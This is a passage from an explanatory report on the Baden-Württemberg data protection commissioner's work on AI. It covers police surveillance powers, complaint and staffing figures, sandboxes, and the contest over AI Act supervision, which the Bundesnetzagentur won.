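The same draft made it easier for public bodies to install cameras by presuming that surveillance of certain buildings, vehicles and other property was proportionate. The office saw serious constitutional problems in this, because most people on camera have done nothing to prompt the surveillance and the presumption prevents their interests from being considered. It also opposed storing recordings for up to two months. Its usual limit is 72 hours, and it knew of no case in which even four weeks had been necessary.

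Another provision allowed cameras to monitor the condition of public property. LfDI Baden-Württemberg warned that the risk of vandalism alone might then justify filming almost any public space, and that the provision must not undermine the Police Act's stricter conditions for video surveillance.

The Police Act gained a new section, 47a, in November 2025. It lets the police use software to analyse data from separate police databases together. The main argument for this is that officers who have to search each database separately may find an important connection too late.

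In February 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court had ruled on similar powers in Hesse and Hamburg. It held that such analysis can be constitutional, but that the legal conditions must become stricter as the police include more data and use more powerful methods. The rules in both states did not meet this requirement.

The Baden-Württemberg office likewise accepted that a power of this kind can be constitutional. It objected to section 47a over which data and whose data the police may include, and over what the automated evaluation may decide. Whose data they include matters because police files also name victims, witnesses and people who only reported a crime. What the evaluation may decide matters because software that finds a connection for an officer to check is much less intrusive than software that itself rates how dangerous someone is.

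## What do the figures show, and what role and resources did Keber want?

The advice on schools, swimming pools and police software came from an office with about 70 posts. Its staff also have to handle every complaint they receive, whether or not it concerns AI, and complaints nearly doubled in 2025.

### Complaints, advice and inspections

LfDI Baden-Württemberg counts its work by calendar year:

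| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 3,796 | 3,817 | 4,034 | 7,673 |
| Inspections | 33 | 71 | 54 | 33 |
| Consultations (excluding telephone advice) | 1,935 | 1,682 | 1,360 | 934 |
| Data breach reports | 2,747 | 2,913 | 3,559 | 4,059 |
| Fine proceedings opened | 213 | 185 | 243 | 314 |

Complaints changed little for three years and then rose by 90%. Data breach reports grew more steadily. According to Keber's review, they rose by almost 20% in 2025, but the office's own figures show an increase of 14%.

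The office's statistics, which go back to 2017, have no separate line for AI. They sort the work by type of procedure, so a complaint about an employer's chatbot is counted the same way as one about a neighbour's camera. The 90% rise in total complaints therefore doesn't show how complaints about AI changed, and these may have grown faster than the total or hardly at all.

Keber gave a separate figure for video surveillance when he presented the 2024 report to a committee of the state parliament. The minutes, Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ständigen Ausschusses* (2025), record 281 complaints about cameras in 2024 and 487 by August 2025. He attributed the increase to cameras that cost almost nothing and people install without any notice. But these 206 extra complaints are only a small part of the overall increase of more than 3,600.

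Keber told the committee on 4 December 2025 that the overall rise in complaints had several causes. The main one was that people increasingly used AI to write complaints, which his staff still had to answer. He expected well over 5,000 complaints for the year, perhaps 6,000, but the final figure was far higher. His camera figures dated from August, so the forecast may also have been out of date.

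Other German authorities also reported sharp rises in 2025, according to heise online's interview with Keber, *Data protection protects the weaker against powerful actors*. Berlin reported a rise of around 50%, and its commissioner noticed that many people had used chatbots to write their complaints. The chatbots made her authority better known but also gave people false expectations about the law. North Rhine-Westphalia recorded almost 45% more submissions. In Hamburg complaints rose by 62%, and AI applications were among the services particularly affected by the complaints.

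Keber's explanation is plausible, since a chatbot can turn a vague grievance into a formal letter in minutes. But he gave no figure for AI-written complaints. People in Berlin and Hamburg also have the same chatbots, so chatbots don't explain why the rise was so much larger in Baden-Württemberg. In the foreword to the 2025 report, he instead took the increase as a sign that people care about how others handle their data. Both explanations may be true, but as complaining gets easier, the number of complaints becomes a weaker measure of how much people care.

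Consultations fell even though the office puts advice first. Keber told the committee that individual advice was giving way to training, which reaches about 40 people in the room and at least as many online, and that advice was increasing overall. The figures support his account up to 2024. Registrations at the office's training centre rose from 3,255 in 2022 to 4,470 in 2024, but fell to 3,205 in 2025. Only advice on legislation clearly grew in 2025, when the office contributed to 142 draft laws and other rules, up from 92. However, the number of consultations doesn't show how long each one took, and Keber said that advice on AI took up a lot of capacity.

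The office had announced checks on AI at work for 2024, but inspections fell that year and again in 2025. Fine proceedings increased, but no heading in the 2025 report's chapter on fines mentions AI. The chapter covers more ordinary cases, such as that of a car dealer fined €120,000 after copies of customers' identity cards and driving licences fell off a waste lorry.

### Requests for staff and descriptions of strain

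According to its 2024 report, LfDI Baden-Württemberg applied for additional posts in the state budget. Towards the end of the talks on the government's draft, it received a suggestion to take the request to parliament, and on 2 October 2024 it wrote to the leaders of the parliamentary groups with a detailed justification. The office writes that the attempt failed and that it would now have to handle considerably more, and more complex, work with fewer people.

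The budget passage gives fast-moving technology and increasingly complicated law as reasons for the request. It doesn't mention AI by name or give the number of posts, so readers can't tell how much of the request was for AI work.

In 2025 the office had 67.5 posts, down from 70.5, after losing three fixed-term posts that parliament had approved for advising schools on digital technology. Keber told the committee that he had about 75 staff, equivalent to 64.3 full-time employees. The reports' figures work out to about 57 complaints per post in 2024 and 114 in 2025.

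When Keber writes about resources, he mostly describes strain without asking for anything. In the foreword to the 2024 report, he wrote that requests for advice on how the new EU digital laws fit with the GDPR had stretched the office beyond its capacity, and that no relief was in sight. The AI Act is one of those laws, but he didn't single it out. A year later he wrote that rising complaints and more complex tasks were taking up all the office's capacity. He told the committee that his staff were overloaded and had to set priorities, so some people waited longer for an answer than he would have liked.

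Keber connects AI and staffing most clearly in his remark about schools. In the 2025 report, LfDI Baden-Württemberg regrets that it could no longer support schools as it had in earlier years, although their need for help had, if anything, grown, especially because of AI. Keber doesn't ask there for the three posts to be restored, though the remark sounds like an argument for doing so. The office bases the remark on its experience and gives no figures for how many schools asked for help, but the claim is believable given how many legal conditions the office itself attaches to AI in schools. Keber announced that AI in education would be a priority in 2026, which he would have to pursue without the specialist team.

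### Who should supervise compliance with the AI Act?

The AI Act requires member states to name market surveillance authorities, which check whether AI systems comply with the Act. In Germany the main candidates were the data protection authorities and the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal agency that regulates telecommunications, energy networks, post and railways.

In the 2024 report, under the heading "AI needs us!", Keber's office argued that data protection authorities should supervise AI systems under the AI Act. Most AI systems process personal data, so these authorities would have to examine many of them anyway. If another authority supervised the same systems under the Act, companies would have to deal with both, although the federal government had said it wanted a leaner structure. The office added that data protection authorities have long experience of weighing fundamental rights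 against each other, including the freedom to run a business.

LfDI Baden-Württemberg also had two legal arguments. The AI Act provides for data protection authorities in several sensitive areas, including biometrics, law enforcement, migration and elections, and LfDI saw no provision that would let Germany choose the Bundesnetzagentur in those areas. The second argument came from the German constitution, under which the states normally carry out such laws and a federal authority can take over only matters that affect the whole country.

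In May 2024 the DSK had proposed a similar division. Federal supervision would cover AI systems sold throughout Germany, while the state authorities would supervise most companies and public bodies that develop or use AI internally. In July the EDPB took up the call for data protection authorities to supervise AI. Keber's office called giving these authorities the role "the only solution" that would both avoid a larger bureaucracy and protect companies and citizens effectively.

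This drew on his older argument against centralisation, that state authorities are close to the organisations they supervise. An office that knows the local schools, hospitals and town halls can advise them before they buy a system, when changes are still easy to make. Some evidence for this comes from the state government, which, in its reply to the 2024 report, called the office's cooperation and advice important to the success of the text assistant F13.

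The case for a single federal authority is that a company selling the same product throughout Germany needs one interpretation of the rules. The DSK's proposal would have addressed much of this concern for products sold nationwide, but less of it for companies that use AI at sites in several states. In addition, many duties in the AI Act concern product safety, where data protection authorities have no obvious advantage, and some of the products process no personal data.

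Politicians also said they didn't want to repeat the "mistakes" of the GDPR. Keber thought this gave a distorted picture in which excessive regulation and enforcement hold back innovation. He pointed out that his office had not fined any volunteer-run association since the GDPR took effect. That is a good answer to fears about fines for village sports clubs, but uncertainty about the rules can delay a company's project even if no one is fined. His office's own guidance on legitimate interest shows how uncertain the rules are.

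The office's argument also leaves out staffing. The office was already working beyond its capacity and had just failed to obtain more posts, yet it wanted a large additional task. Keber may have expected the task to bring new posts, but the section arguing for the task gives no estimate of how many he would have needed.

### The debate in the state parliament

Parliament's Standing Committee discussed the 2024 report almost nine months after receiving it. A Green member asked what Keber thought of the plans to supervise AI at federal level. A Christian Democrat asked about centralising data protection supervision in general, though his impression was that the existing authorities worked together quite well. The minutes record no answer from Keber to either question. This was a missed opportunity, because the state parliament decides on his staff posts and could have supported his position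 politically.

The state government had been just as reserved in its written reply of June 2025. It noted that neither the federal government nor the state had settled the question, and that the state would name an authority unless the federal government took over the task. It agreed with Keber that gaps in the legal basis for AI in public administration needed specific legislation, but warned against hindering innovation with too much regulation.

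Much of the discussion was about more familiar matters, such as birthday announcements in local gazettes and the cameras on Tesla cars. A Social Democrat asked about police software from the American company Palantir. According to the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, Keber replied that his office had advised on the law, but nobody had involved it when the money for the software went into the budget. He had at least three criticisms of the law and still intended to examine the software.

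When asked about bureaucracy, Keber was open to easing some GDPR duties for very small businesses that don't usually handle sensitive data. He wondered why a baker should have to follow the same documentation rules as Google.

The minutes record no new request for posts. The committee recommended, without a formal vote, that parliament take note of the report and the government's reply. It took no position on staffing or on who should supervise AI.

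### The federal decision

By then, the federal digital ministry had presented a draft law in September 2025, and the DSK had criticised it in October. According to Hausding's *Abstimmung über die Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the federal parliament scheduled its debate on the government's bill for 11 June 2026. On 12 June, ntv's *Bundesnetzagentur wird zentrale Aufsichtsbehörde für Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland* (2026) reported that the law had passed and that the Bundesnetzagentur would be Germany's central contact point and supervisory authority for AI.

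The Bundesrat, which represents the states, then cleared the way for the law. TÜV-Verband's *KI-MIG*, a statement by the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, welcomed bringing market surveillance together in one agency and called for the agency to build capacity quickly. In July 2026 the press release *Bundesnetzagentur übernimmt zentrale Rolle bei der Umsetzung der KI-Verordnung* (2026) announced that the agency was taking on its central role immediately.

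Keber had therefore lost the argument over the central role, but his office kept its powers under the GDPR. Dr. Datenschutz's *KI-Aufsicht für Unternehmen*, a post on a data protection consultancy's blog, argues that data protection authorities usually still matter more than the Bundesnetzagentur to companies using AI. The consultancy has an interest in saying so, but the cases in Keber's reports also support this view. The radiology software and the meeting transcripts, for example, mainly raised GDPR questions. Companies using such systems may now have to deal with two authorities, as his office had warned.

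### Advice, product design and sandboxes

Keber intends to keep putting advice first. He told the committee he wanted his office to be known for recognising good practice as well as for fines, and cited a rural district that had won an award for its data protection wiki. This approach makes sense for a small office, because one training course can prevent many mistakes. But advice mainly reaches organisations that want to comply. Inspections can also find those that don't, though 33 a year is very few for a state of this size.

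Keber also prioritises data protection by design, which means building safeguards into a product from the start. In June 2025 the DSK published guidance on technical and organisational measures for AI systems, mainly for manufacturers and developers. In the heise online interview, Keber said the law could make manufacturers more responsible for this, so that small and medium-sized companies would no longer carry the main burden when choosing and using products.

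Keber has high hopes for AI regulatory sandboxes. Baden-Württemberg already has more than 20 "real-world laboratories" for trying out new technology, but they lack the legal effects of sandboxes under the AI Act. Sandbox participants may reuse personal data for a purpose other than the original one under certain conditions. Each sandbox project has a plan, milestones, a fixed end date and a final report on what is permissible. Keber considers the resulting legal certainty extremely valuable to companies and expects his own staff to learn from the projects.

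His office helped found MindBW, a network that prepares such projects and brings together health researchers, ethicists and the appliedAI Institute for Europe, among others. In December 2025 it was also working on questions from a neuropathology research project at Heidelberg University Hospital that might use a sandbox.

Asked about the risk of abuse, Keber replied that a sandbox is not a lawless space. The fixed end date should prevent tests from going on forever. A harder problem is that the office would help shape projects that it might later have to criticise as a supervisor. Sandboxes also take a lot of staff time, and there would be many more of them if the state adopted the office's proposal that AI in public administration be tested in a sandbox first unless it is only slightly intrusive.

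### The DSK's work on AI

Keber's influence beyond the state comes largely through the DSK. His office co-chairs the DSK's permanent working group on AI, which follows the technology and its regulation and recommends action. The group is also supposed to promote supervision that is proportionate to the risk and leaves room for innovation. The guidance on retrieval-augmented generation was one of its early results.

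In 2026 Baden-Württemberg also chairs the DSK. Keber aims for uniform application of the law, closer cooperation with other regulators and a constructive role in reforming the GDPR and the AI Act. He rejects the idea that the German authorities constantly disagree, and says they normally reach a consensus and can otherwise decide by majority. The DSK also wants a permanent secretariat, which would meet some of the demand for uniformity without taking powers away from the states. Politicians were discussing removing those powers, but there was no draft law yet.

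In the interview, Keber sets out these aims but names no new AI guidance from his time as chair. The DSK had asked for new legal bases for AI, but Keber objects to the Digital Omnibus introducing them through a fast-track procedure that, he says, was originally meant for correcting typos. The Omnibus would use the same procedure to change the definition of personal data and people's rights over their data, and he fears that rushing such changes could leave the law worse than before.
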